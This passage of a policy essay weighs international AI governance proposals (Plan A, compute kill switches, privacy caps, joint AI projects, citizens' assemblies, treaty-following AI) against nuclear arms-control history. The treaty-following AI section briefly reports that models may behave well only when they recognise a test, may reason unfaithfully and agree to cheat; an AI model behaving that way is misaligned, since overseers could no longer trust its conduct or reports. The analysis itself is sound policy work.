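This could describe quite different distributions of compute. Suppose there are exactly ten such companies, including the leader. If the other nine each have a quarter of the leader's compute, the leader has 31% of the group's total and the top five have 62%. If all ten have equal compute, the leader has 10% and the top five have 50%. At the end of 2025, five companies owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI could track, so the less equal distribution would be only a modest improvement. This comparison is loose because Epoch AI counts owners, and some leading developers rent their compute.

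The number of countries matters at least as much as the number of companies. A government can give the same secret order to every company on its territory, so ten companies in three countries may amount to only three independent powers. Foreign competitors would still help if people could use them, but Alexander points out that the US can make foreign companies block American customers, and that only people with some technical skill would get around the block.

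Other states would accept the rules in return for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and calls the benefits a nice gesture, because no other country could do much with AI. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this badly underestimates them, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and leverage and would bargain over access, exemptions and security guarantees. Friedman is surely right about the countries that the chip industry depends on. A country without leverage would have to rely on benefits that a later American or Chinese leader could withdraw.

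The deal would also lock in part of the current US lead over China. In the scenario, the US gives up its lead in algorithms but secures a lasting advantage in compute. Kokotajlo says negotiators could change these terms. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) reports two critics' view that China would never sign an agreement that kept it in second place. If China did sign, the treaty would give the US a right to keep a lead that American companies happened to have in 2029.

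### Making the compute destructible

If the two governments went back to racing after several years of growth in the world's chip supply, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when the deal began. Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to prevent this by letting each side disable the other's new data centres.

One method is a kill switch controlled by the rival. Another is to build the data centres in third countries, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. China could then destroy American chips without attacking the United States, and Kokotajlo hopes this could happen without bloodshed.

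1a3orn thinks leaders would be afraid to sign the agreement because either country could then cripple the other's economy for reasons unrelated to AI. If China came to depend less on AI than the US did, it might gain by destroying everyone's chips, including its own. China might worry about an unstable American president. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas evidence of a dangerous AI project would have to be interpreted by experts, who often disagree.

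Friedman also doubts that making data centres vulnerable would make the peace more stable, and objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land. Their governments would have to host targets in a dispute between other countries, and might ask for a high price or a switch of their own.

For people who fear oppression, how the shutdown switch works matters more than where it is. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distinguishes between a switch that lets any of a few powers shut down everybody's compute and one that lets a power shut out people it considers enemies while exempting itself. A power that used the first kind would lose its own compute too, which makes it a poor tool for controlling anyone. In Alexander's description, software on the chips would eventually let either the US or China halt them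 at any time. If that software could halt some data centres and leave others running, it would be closer to the second kind. A treaty could rule this out by requiring the switch to halt every data centre at once.

### Settling disputes by telephone

Governments would presumably want a way to settle disputes before anyone used the switch, and 1a3orn's main complaint is that Plan A doesn't provide one. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The US president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the US adopts one too. Eventually countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

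1a3orn argues that agreements usually exist to replace this sort of contest, as the World Trade Organization's dispute process was supposed to do. The gap may also be hard to fill, because a procedure that suited the United States would probably not suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

One of the plan's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose. The writer thinks muddling through with public research and destructible compute would be much better than the present situation, and offered to adopt a better procedure if anyone could design one. Kokotajlo hopes technical experts will make more of the decisions in time.

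This is a fair answer to whether Plan A beats having no deal, but it is less reassuring for a country with little bargaining power. Even if Brazilians read all the evidence about a training method and concluded that it was safe, the US and China could still ban it in Brazil. If the two governments spent the first few years settling everything between themselves, they would have little reason to accept a procedure that could overrule them.

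### How much use would be private?

Plan A would make research public, but people's conversations with AI should stay private. Kokotajlo says the data centres serving customers would remain private. 1a3orn argues that they wouldn't, because devices on the network cables would give governments physical access to the readable text passing through them. If most of the economy runs on AI, that text could include a company's designs and a politician's campaign strategy.

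1a3orn reports that the plan would set worldwide caps on three levels of privacy. At the middle level, "probabilistic" zero data retention, companies would apparently keep only some exchanges. The last two columns below follow from the caps, assuming the world uses all the permitted compute and has eight billion people.

| Protection | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the total | Compute per person |
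|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% | One for every 80,000 people |
| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% | One for every 80 people |
| No such protection | 100 billion | 99.9% | 12.5 each |

So only one millionth of the compute would have a full guarantee of privacy. The group's rule on data retention also limits privacy, since it allows true zero data retention only for models behind the frontier. The writer who replied to 1a3orn did not dispute the figures but said that Plan A would still work if a much larger fraction were private.

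These shares are for a distant future with 100 billion H100-equivalents, about 5,000 times the current stock if every frontier chip in use today counts as roughly one. In a world with 200 million H100-equivalents, the two protected levels could cover half of all use, but full protection would cover only 0.05%. The share of conversations could be larger than the share of compute, since older and smaller models take little compute to run. But nobody could get private help from the best available AI, including people who may especially need it because they have the most to fear from a government.

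Defenders of the plan answer that governments can already access these conversations. One commenter on 1a3orn's post noted that the US government could in theory monitor anything that runs on large American servers. Another replied that officials currently have to demand the data from a company and give a reason, and that direct access to the hardware would remove this step. The step is worth keeping because it lets the company refuse, and a court may side with the company.

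The plan's writer also argued that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a shutdown. That may be true, but it does not explain why Plan A protects privacy much less carefully than it protects the deal. As 1a3orn points out, the plan has elaborate arrangements to stop either government from cheating on compute but nothing similar to stop them from ignoring zero data retention.

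### The ban on new open-weight models

People who distrust every AI company can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own computers. From 2030, Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models, but nobody would search for existing copies.

The group wants the ban because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Doing this takes far less computing power than training a dangerous model from published code. Kokotajlo expects that without the ban terrorists would eventually engineer a pandemic, but thinks better defences might make even this survivable. His team has told 1a3orn that Plan A would still work without the ban.

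Alexander suspects that companies will stop giving models away in any case. The latest ones cost over $100 million to train in 2026, and a company would be less willing to give away one that cost $10 billion. Governments may also ban free models for security reasons. Plan A would replace them with published algorithms, so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable model and offer it under another country's laws.

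That helps companies much more than it helps individuals. 1a3orn points out that open weights let a medium-sized business run AI on servers it controls, and let small providers sell private AI to everyone else. Even people who never use open weights benefit from having the option, as they do with strong encryption. If only a few suspicious-looking people could have private AI, using it would attract attention.

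Researchers disagree about which kind of openness makes AI easier to check. The group prefers open code and training records to open weights, because weights are an unreadable mass of numbers. A commenter on its reply to Krier prefers open weights, because researchers have more techniques for examining a finished model than for predicting its behaviour from its training data. Plan A would allow some of this work on the research campuses, but only with both governments monitoring it.

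### What happens if the plan succeeds

The scenario ends with a transfer of power that would be very hard to reverse. Around 2040, once researchers are sure they can trust the AIs, governments give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes final control over nuclear weapons. Human leaders still run day-to-day policy, but the AIs refuse to cooperate if a leader attempts a coup or orders an unprovoked nuclear attack.

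Each country could give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. Those values might include respect for elections in a democracy, or the party's right to rule in a one-party state. An AI that upheld the party's right to rule could block every revolution as well as every coup. The state would then have, with other countries' agreement, something close to the perfectly loyal armed force that Forethought warns about.

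The rest of Plan A does not require this step. Kokotajlo says that governments could keep extending the pause, and Mowshowitz reports that the plan's writers would prefer a slower handover than the one they depicted. Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the scenario, would also prefer a slower one. Waiting would carry a much lower risk of entrenchment, at least until countries had agreed on how citizens could replace the values their government had chosen.

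### Which parts would governments keep?

Krier's strongest objection is that Plan A would give governments tools of repression without enough checks on how they use them. Krier argues that states have caused more of history's horrors than companies have, and under the plan they would have devices on network cables and the power to shut down most AI training. In Krier's view, the inspections are "basically designed to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse".

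The group replies that a US president can already take over a company under the Defense Production Act or use export controls to stop it from selling a model. The network devices would let the public and foreign governments see what American officials can see now. A commenter objected that a president who uses existing powers faces political backlash and may lose in court. The reply is also more convincing for the research campuses, where everybody could read the records, than for the inference data centres, where the monitoring would not be public.

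Alexander thinks that talk of a surveillance state is exaggerated, and compares the chip rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and submit to inspections. These controls annoy doctors but have not led to dictatorship. Chip companies might go from about the middle of regulated industries, ranked by how heavily they are regulated, to the 95th percentile. The US government introduced several similar chip rules in January 2026, and few people noticed.

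The comparison is persuasive for factories but less reassuring for customers, because a pharmacy also records each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read. The AI equivalent would be a record of who used which model and for what. Ramez Naam, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the proposals profoundly authoritarian despite their anti-authoritarian intent. Mowshowitz answers that democracies imposed harsher restrictions during Covid and the world wars and remained democracies. This answer does not cover China, which would take on the same powers and is not a democracy.

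Buterin suggests delaying the most intrusive measures. Governments could agree in advance on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic, and become much more willing to slow AI down if enough of them appeared. People who think the danger is imaginary could accept this because they would expect the measures never to take effect. Mowshowitz doubts that governments would honour such a promise, since they have already crossed many supposed red lines.

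Alexander concedes the plan's most important weakness, which is that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and leave out the duty to publish algorithms. The group's own judgements make this seem likely. Kokotajlo says its members put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at about 5% to 20%, and that total research transparency is probably the least likely part. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would be good enough. One team member wrote that total research transparency is not "load bearing" and that weaker versions are consistent with the plan.

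That may be correct for preventing a race, but the group's case that the agreement would prevent abuse of power depends heavily on publication. Without it, the chip registers, the ceiling and the monitoring would remain, but the evidence would go only to governments. Ngo complains that the scenario makes it hard to tell recommendations from predictions, and the difference matters a great deal here. Negotiators could make it harder to keep the monitoring while dropping publication by letting a country inspect another's data centres only while it published its own research.

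Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the whole plan. The most likely cause would be regulators approving a dangerous AI by mistake, and the second most likely would be a breakdown of the deal. He also concedes that a complete shutdown might concentrate power less than Plan A would. He prefers Plan A mainly because he doubts that a shutdown would survive a change of president.

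## Voting rules, rotating leadership and jointly run AI projects

Plan A has no rule about whose consent a treaty body needs before it can act, so the US and China would settle disputes by bargaining. Other proposals would weight members' votes, give several states an off-switch or bring in people from outside government. Most of these safeguards protect member states from one another, and few protect the public.

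### Three members, three thresholds

Suppose three states run an AI inspectorate. A has 40% of the votes, B has 35% and C has 25%. Each state's power depends less on these weights than on the share of votes needed to pass a decision.

Under a simple majority, any two members can win, so C has as much influence as A. At a threshold of 65%, A can win with either partner, but B and C together have only 60%, so A has a veto. At 80%, all three have vetoes, because no two of them have enough votes.

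The Banzhaf measure quantifies this by counting the winning combinations in which a member's vote is decisive, meaning that the others would lose without it. A member's power is its share of all decisive votes. At 65%, A is decisive in all three winning combinations, while B and C are decisive in one each. A therefore has three of the five decisive votes, or 60% of the power.

| Votes needed | Winning combinations | Who has a veto | Power of A, B and C | Chance of passing if each member is 50% likely to agree | Chance if each is 80% likely to agree |
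|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | AB, AC, BC, ABC | Nobody | 33%, 33%, 33% | 50% | 90% |
| At least 65% | AB, AC, ABC | A | 60%, 20%, 20% | 37.5% | 77% |
| At least 80% | ABC | Everybody | 33%, 33%, 33% | 12.5% | 51% |

A simple majority stops any one state from blocking the inspectorate's work, but it lets B and C send inspectors into A's data centres over A's objections. A superpower in A's position would probably refuse to join. The 65% threshold protects A from this and still requires A to find a partner, but the two of them can then overrule the other small state. Unanimity protects all three governments, but about half of all proposals fail even when each member is 80% likely to support them. The US and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over the veto in 1946 when discussing the Baruch Plan for atomic energy.

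Small changes in a treaty's wording can greatly change how much power each member has. If the treaty required more than 65% instead of at least 65%, A and C together would fall just short, and C's vote would never be decisive. Alliances can also change members' power, but the Banzhaf measure doesn't account for them because it treats every combination of votes as equally likely. If B and C always voted together, they would win every simple-majority vote and A would have no power.

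A deadlock can keep a power in place or end it, depending on whether the power expires by default. Suppose the inspectorate has an emergency power to close data centres, all three members must agree to any change, and each is independently 50% likely to agree. A vote to repeal the power has an 87.5% chance of failing, but if the power expires unless the members renew it, it has an 87.5% chance of ending. A high voting threshold therefore helps prevent entrenchment when it applies to granting or renewing a power, and makes entrenchment worse when it applies to removing one. A treaty could require all three members to agree before an emergency starts and allow any one of them to end it.

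### What a rotating chair controls

Rotation limits how long one state can hold the chair. Whether that protects anyone depends on what the chair can do.

Control of the agenda can give a member more power than extra votes. Suppose A, B and C each want a new joint data centre at home. A's second choice is B, B's is C, and C's is A. They vote on two sites at a time, by simple majority. A's site beats B's, B's beats C's, and C's beats A's. If A chairs the meeting, it can put B's site against C's first. B's site wins, then loses to A's. B or C could get its own site by changing the order, although members who anticipated this could vote tactically to defeat it.

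Rotation spreads this advantage among members when similar decisions come up often. But members may choose the main data centre or the first director only once, and the state that holds the chair at the time gets the benefit. A chair that appoints senior staff can also leave allies in those posts when its turn ends. If the chair has emergency powers, rotation could make things worse, because every member would eventually get to use them, including the least trustworthy, and a government that wanted to seize a trained model would need only one turn to do it.

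The best-known rotating post is the presidency of the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet. Each country holds it for six months. *A window of opportunity?*, a study of the presidency's relevance in the public eye, describes the post as having lost political importance. The Lisbon Treaty gave the European Council, where heads of government meet, a permanent president, partly to end the grandstanding and uneven leadership that came with rotation. The rotating presidency now helps the ministers' daily work run smoothly. Three successive presidencies draw up a common agenda, and each country adds its own priorities.

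This suggests that a rotating chair has some influence over what a body discusses. It doesn't show how often the chair changes a decision, and it gives little reason to expect rotation to restrain a powerful executive. European governments stopped rotating the more senior post because they wanted continuity.

None of the four joint AI projects compared below has a rotating chair, nor does the MIRI agreement or Plan A. The closest equivalent is the group of elected states on the council in the If Anyone Builds It draft, because its membership could change.

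### Four plans for building AI together

A joint project needs stronger safeguards than an inspectorate because it would own powerful AI as well as police it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most centralised version, in which one international body would be the world's only legal developer of advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes "Intelsat for AGI", named after an organisation that ran a global satellite network. Forethought uses "AGI" to mean AI that could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy combines a central project with off-switches that member states share. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by Oxford's AI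 Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of middle powers.

| Project | Members | Decision rule | Control of the trained model | Protection against capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all countries | None | The consortium, at one secure site or a few | Staff vetting, strict secrecy and shared benefits |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, and others that buy shares | Simple majority, with the US holding 52%; two thirds for major decisions | Each founder holds an encrypted part | Consent of six founders for major decisions; kill switches |
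| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | Any participating state | Strong executive; harsher penalties need more votes | The central organisation, which gives states monitored access | About 30% of members can switch off compute; a parliament can dismiss the executive |
| Middle-power partnership | Countries other than the US and China with substantial AI resources | None; appointed leaders under government oversight | The founding members | Members' differing interests |

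MAGIC would have the most power and the fewest checks. Members would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere else, and cloud companies would enforce the ban. The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and only then build stronger ones. Its researchers would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives, face prison for leaking secrets, and be barred from joining a similar project after leaving. These rules would make it harder to steal a model but would also silence the people most likely to notice an abuse. The proposal makes no exception for whistleblowers.

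Hausenloy and colleagues would share the benefits fairly among members but vet research before showing it even to member governments. A member country could therefore be unaware of what the consortium was building. *Taking control* (2023), a later account of MAGIC, promises democratic oversight and would let work go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe and beneficial. This protection would depend almost entirely on which leaders and experts made that judgment.

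Forethought's design is much more specific and has a precedent in Intelsat, which the US, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia created in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US started with 60.1% of the votes, enough to win any simple-majority vote alone. But 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the US also needed some European votes. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement for some decisions, including budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them if the other three supported the US. Members agreed unanimously on most things, perhaps because the rules gave the US a reason to bargain before it called a vote.

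In the AI version, the US would have 52% of the shares. The UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would have 15% between them. The US could decide ordinary questions alone, so by the Banzhaf measure it would have all the power over them. Major decisions, including limits on the AI's values, the release of a model and changes to the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

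The requirement for six founders matters because, without it, the US could be able to make major decisions alone, depending on how votes are counted. Companies could buy shares but not vote, and the proposal does not specify whether their shares count towards the total. Suppose the founders are the only voters so far. If the total includes every share, the founders have 67% between them, and almost any one of them could block a major decision. If it includes only the founders' votes, the US has 52 out of 67, or 78%, and passes the two-thirds threshold alone. The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the requirement for six founders, so under the second reading the US could rewrite the treaty by itself.

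Forethought also proposes physical protections against an American takeover. Half of the compute would be outside the US, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and nobody could decrypt the model without six founders. These are better safeguards than a promise, but somebody has to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the data centres would be in the US, so protection might depend mostly on the kill switches.

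Forethought expects a coalition of democracies to be less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because its members would fear one another and demand checks. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader probably wouldn't. This is a good argument for a coalition with fairly equal votes, but in this one the US would hold the median vote on every ordinary decision. Forethought also admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. The founders would help decide which other countries were "in good standing", and those that were not would lose all AI-related trade.

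The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy gives small countries more power, mainly by making a joint AI project easy to stop. It would put most frontier compute under one organisation with a strong executive, modelled on the body that ran the European Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s. About 30% of the members could switch off computing facilities even if the organisation objected. In extreme cases, a country could attack the facilities, which would be built far from towns for that reason.

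In an organisation with 20 members, six could use the switch, so a majority could not shield a dangerous project. If the treaty counted weighted votes instead, A or B in the three-state example could use the switch alone, and C's vote would never be decisive. A low threshold also makes blackmail easier. Once hospitals, banks and factories ran on the shared compute, six allied governments could threaten to turn it off unless others met their demands. The organisation would also monitor everything that passed between its AIs and the outside world, and the off-switch would be a very crude way to protect people's private conversations.

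The middle-power partnership is the least dangerous of the four if somebody captures it, because other developers could compete with it. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the US has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. They think other countries could still build competitive models by pooling their resources, partly because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China.

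The founders would decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or release it. Abecassis and colleagues expect the founders' differing interests to make it hard for them to withhold the technology. This seems plausible for sharing among the founders, but a country outside the partnership would have no vote, and the founders might all be willing to exclude it. The partnership would also begin with American chips, so the US government could put pressure on it without being a member.

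### A citizens' assembly

Member governments are poor judges of their own conduct, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore wants people from outside government to have a say. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) describe what is essentially a trust dilemma among companies as well as countries. They think solving it requires both verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators who work for AI companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government, but a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments might.

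Landemore proposed a fuller plan a month earlier in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People from many countries would then discuss and revise the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the draft. The United Nations would convene the global assembly to keep the companies from controlling the process.

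No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but campaigners can still cite. A country that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip deals. But the countries that control the chips would have to impose that penalty, so it would put much more pressure on Brazil than on the United States.

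Organisers seem able to run such consultations but seem to struggle to make powerful institutions act on the results. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Anthropic tested a model trained on principles from about 1,000 Americans in 2023 and found it less biased in some respects. Yet Landemore, who advised OpenAI on a programme that funded ten teams to collect public views, complains that the programme fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models again came from a small internal team, with some outside advice.

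Public assemblies have a similar problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) found that ordinary political channels often undercut the influence of randomly chosen citizens. One response is to make the assembly permanent. In German-speaking Belgium, a standing council of 24 citizens replaces eight of its members by lottery every six months and can choose up to three subjects for larger assemblies to debate (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). This rotation makes the council hard to capture because nobody can know who will be on it in two years. But its main power is over the agenda, and it operates in a small region with free elections.

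A global citizens' assembly would need a fair lottery in China too, where the government could influence who took part or punish members for what they said. Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang proposed a global assembly on AI in Fortune (2023), citing a 2021 online pilot on climate change. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that by March 2025 organisers were setting up a global citizens' assembly that would start with climate. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign active in 2026, wants to build such assemblies into international talks. Neither effort gives citizens a vote in a treaty body.

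Citizens' assemblies would suit some decisions better than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies usually lack the knowledge to diagnose a technical failure, and that giving them the details could be dangerous. An emergency may also need a response within hours. By contrast, a proposal to remove a treaty's privacy protections would rarely be urgent, and governments have a clear conflict of interest. If such an amendment needed an assembly's consent, two governments could not lawfully make it on their own, although they could still ignore the assembly if they were willing to do so publicly.

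### Courts and expiry dates

A court can protect one person against every government in the treaty, which no voting rule does, but its rulings can be hard to enforce. A national court relies on its own government to obey, and this works much better in some member countries than in others. An international court has no police, so it would have more influence if the treaty specified penalties in advance for governments that defied its rulings, such as suspending their chip deliveries. Courts in countries that supply the project could also help. If the treaty let citizens sue in the Netherlands, for example, a Dutch judge might be able to stop ASML from servicing a chip factory that supplied an abusive government.

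A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date, which puts the burden on those who want to keep it. Among the joint-project designs, Intelsat for AGI comes closest to having one. Its members would have to replace the first treaty within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The idea comes from Intelsat itself, whose temporary 1964 agreement committed the US to negotiate a permanent one later. Talks began in 1969. Under the new terms, which took effect in 1973, the American share of votes could not exceed 40%, and the American company that managed the system had to hand over the job by 1979.

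So a dominant country has accepted a deadline and given up control of an important technology. But Forethought notes that everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink, so the US was giving up power it would probably have lost anyway. AI might instead widen the lead. Five years after building AGI, the US might no longer need Dutch machines or Japanese engineers, and its partners would have little to bargain with. A deadline before AGI would protect them better. The treaty would also need to specify what happens if the talks fail, since a promise to negotiate does not by itself end anyone's powers.

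If a whole AI treaty expired on a known date, countries could stockpile chips in advance and start racing as soon as it ended. It would be safer to keep the limits on AI in place and put short expiry dates on the powers that most affect citizens, such as access to user records or the monitoring of researchers. Someone would still have to make officials stop using expired powers. Courts could refuse evidence that police had gathered under them, and inspectors could check that governments had disconnected the monitoring equipment.

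### AI agents that obey treaties

Governments might also build some of the enforcement into AI. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for relevant provisions, interpret them and, if necessary, consult an arbitration body's rulings. It would then estimate the chance that the action was illegal and refuse if that chance was too high.

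If this worked, governments could rely less on intrusive inspections. It might also restore some of the restraint lost when AI replaces soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines agreed to requests to cheat much more often than people did. An agent loyal only to its government could break a treaty with no fear of prison and no conscience that might lead it to talk to a journalist.

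Current models seem better at writing legal arguments than at reliably following the law. At the 2025 Jessup competition, a contest for law students, AI-written submissions received average to superior marks, and a few were nearly perfect, though judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. In another experiment, models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law but used unsuitable sources when they tried to identify one. *Treaty-Following AI* also warns that models may behave well only when they recognise a test, and that their written reasoning may not reflect how they reached a decision.

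Other countries would still have to check which agents a government was using. The government could show inspectors a law-abiding model and run a different one in its security service, or retrain the inspected model after they left. Governments would also try to control the arbitration body. If the US and China appointed its members together, the two countries could change what millions of agents would do by having a single clause reinterpreted.

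The protection also extends only as far as the treaty's terms. An agent that followed the MIRI agreement perfectly could still help the police track down a dissident, because nothing in that agreement forbids it. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that countries might ban agents from supporting coups against governments that are "democratically elected or simply incumbent". A ban that covered any incumbent government would protect dictators as well. Depending on how the treaty defined a coup, agents that refused to help an army overthrow a parliament might also refuse to help people remove a ruler who had abolished one.

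## What nuclear and chemical arms control did to the distribution of power

Governments have already tried, or at least negotiated, many of the arrangements in the AI treaty drafts. In nuclear and chemical arms control, they discussed international ownership and punishments that no state could veto, gave a few states special status, and let foreign inspectors into secret sites. The results varied, and the safeguards mostly protected governments.

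### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed creating an International Atomic Development Authority. Under *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium and thorium supplies, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Countries would need its licence for safer work, such as running research reactors, and it would keep reviewing which work counted as safe.

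Ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If the Authority alone could lawfully make bomb material, anyone else's plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. MAGIC, the proposed AI consortium with a monopoly on advanced development, relies on the same logic.

Baruch wanted the Authority to spread its plants around the world so that no country had too many. But a government could seize the plant on its own territory, and Baruch thought it might then be able to build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Punishment would have to be quick, so Baruch said "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," which meant that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would lose their usual right to block it.

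The United States would have given up its veto too, but it had much less to fear from a vote because most of the commission's 12 members were friendly to it. When the commission voted on the plan in December 1946, ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

The order of the steps also favoured the Americans. They would stop making bombs and dispose of those they had only after the control system was working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and factories to outsiders while its rival stayed armed. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The Americans would then have had to disarm before they could be sure that nobody else was building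 a bomb.

The Soviet Union later offered to start the ban and the controls at the same time, according to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, but the two sides never agreed. A fairer timetable might not have produced an agreement. Soviet records in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949.

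The plan would have given the Authority enormous power, and Baruch left most of the limits on it to a future charter. He told the commission that governments belonged to their peoples, but he did not propose a court where people could challenge the Authority. He suggested that the UN could punish individuals under the principles of the Nuremberg trials.

The plan's failure also concentrated power. Congress put American nuclear research under strict government secrecy in 1946, and presidents later acquired sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Soviet leaders answered to even fewer people. It is hard to say whether the Authority would have been more dangerous than this, but the arms race did not protect against rule by a few.

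### Five states with a special status

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, let a small group of countries keep nuclear weapons and barred its other members from acquiring them. It recognises as a nuclear-weapon state any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. China first tested a bomb in October 1964, so a cut-off three years earlier would have excluded it.

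The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The five do not have to accept the same inspections, though all have volunteered some civilian sites. In return for the other members' promise, Article VI commits the five to negotiate towards disarmament, but it sets no deadline. Each of the five can also block changes to its status, because any amendment needs the approval of all five as well as a majority of members.

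For 25 years, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had a way to put pressure on the nuclear powers. The treaty was due to expire in 1995 unless its members extended it, and they could have chosen another fixed term and demanded progress on disarmament before the next renewal. Instead, they extended it indefinitely in return for promises that included regular reviews and a treaty banning nuclear tests. Countries signed the test ban in 1996, but it is still not in force. An expiry date gives weaker states leverage only if they keep renewing for limited periods, and in 1995 many of them worried more about losing the treaty than about losing that leverage.

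The five nuclear-weapon states were still resisting demands for disarmament in 2026. That May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. An early draft of its conclusions included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean states may possess nuclear weapons indefinitely. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft omitted this principle, along with criticism of countries that were modernising and enlarging their arsenals.

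Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five states' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) also blames the five states, along with the dispute over Iran. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Three Strikes* (2026) notes that China's arsenal is growing rapidly and that the last arms control agreement between the United States and Russia has expired.

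The other members still gained from the bargain, because a country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do the same. They also benefited as the world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, though this happened mainly because Washington and Moscow made cuts that suited them both. The other members could not make the five nuclear-weapon states give up the privilege of keeping their weapons.

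The IAEA shares power more widely than the NPT does. Its board has 35 seats, of which the outgoing board fills 13 with countries that are among the most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide or in their region. All the agency's members elect the other 22. No country has a veto, and most decisions need a simple majority. If everybody votes, the 13 need the votes of at least five elected members to win. A similar board for AI would almost certainly always include the US and China, but the two could not run it by themselves, whereas they could run the council in the MIRI agreement that way.

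However, the board has little power to punish violations. It can report them to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear states has a veto. Stronger countries may also act without the council. At the 2026 conference, Iran's representative complained that two countries with nuclear weapons, the US and Israel, had attacked Iran. The American representative called Iran a prolific violator and accused it of denying the IAEA access and information. Both complaints can be true, but Iran could not have bombed an American reactor over a broken disarmament promise without risking its own destruction.

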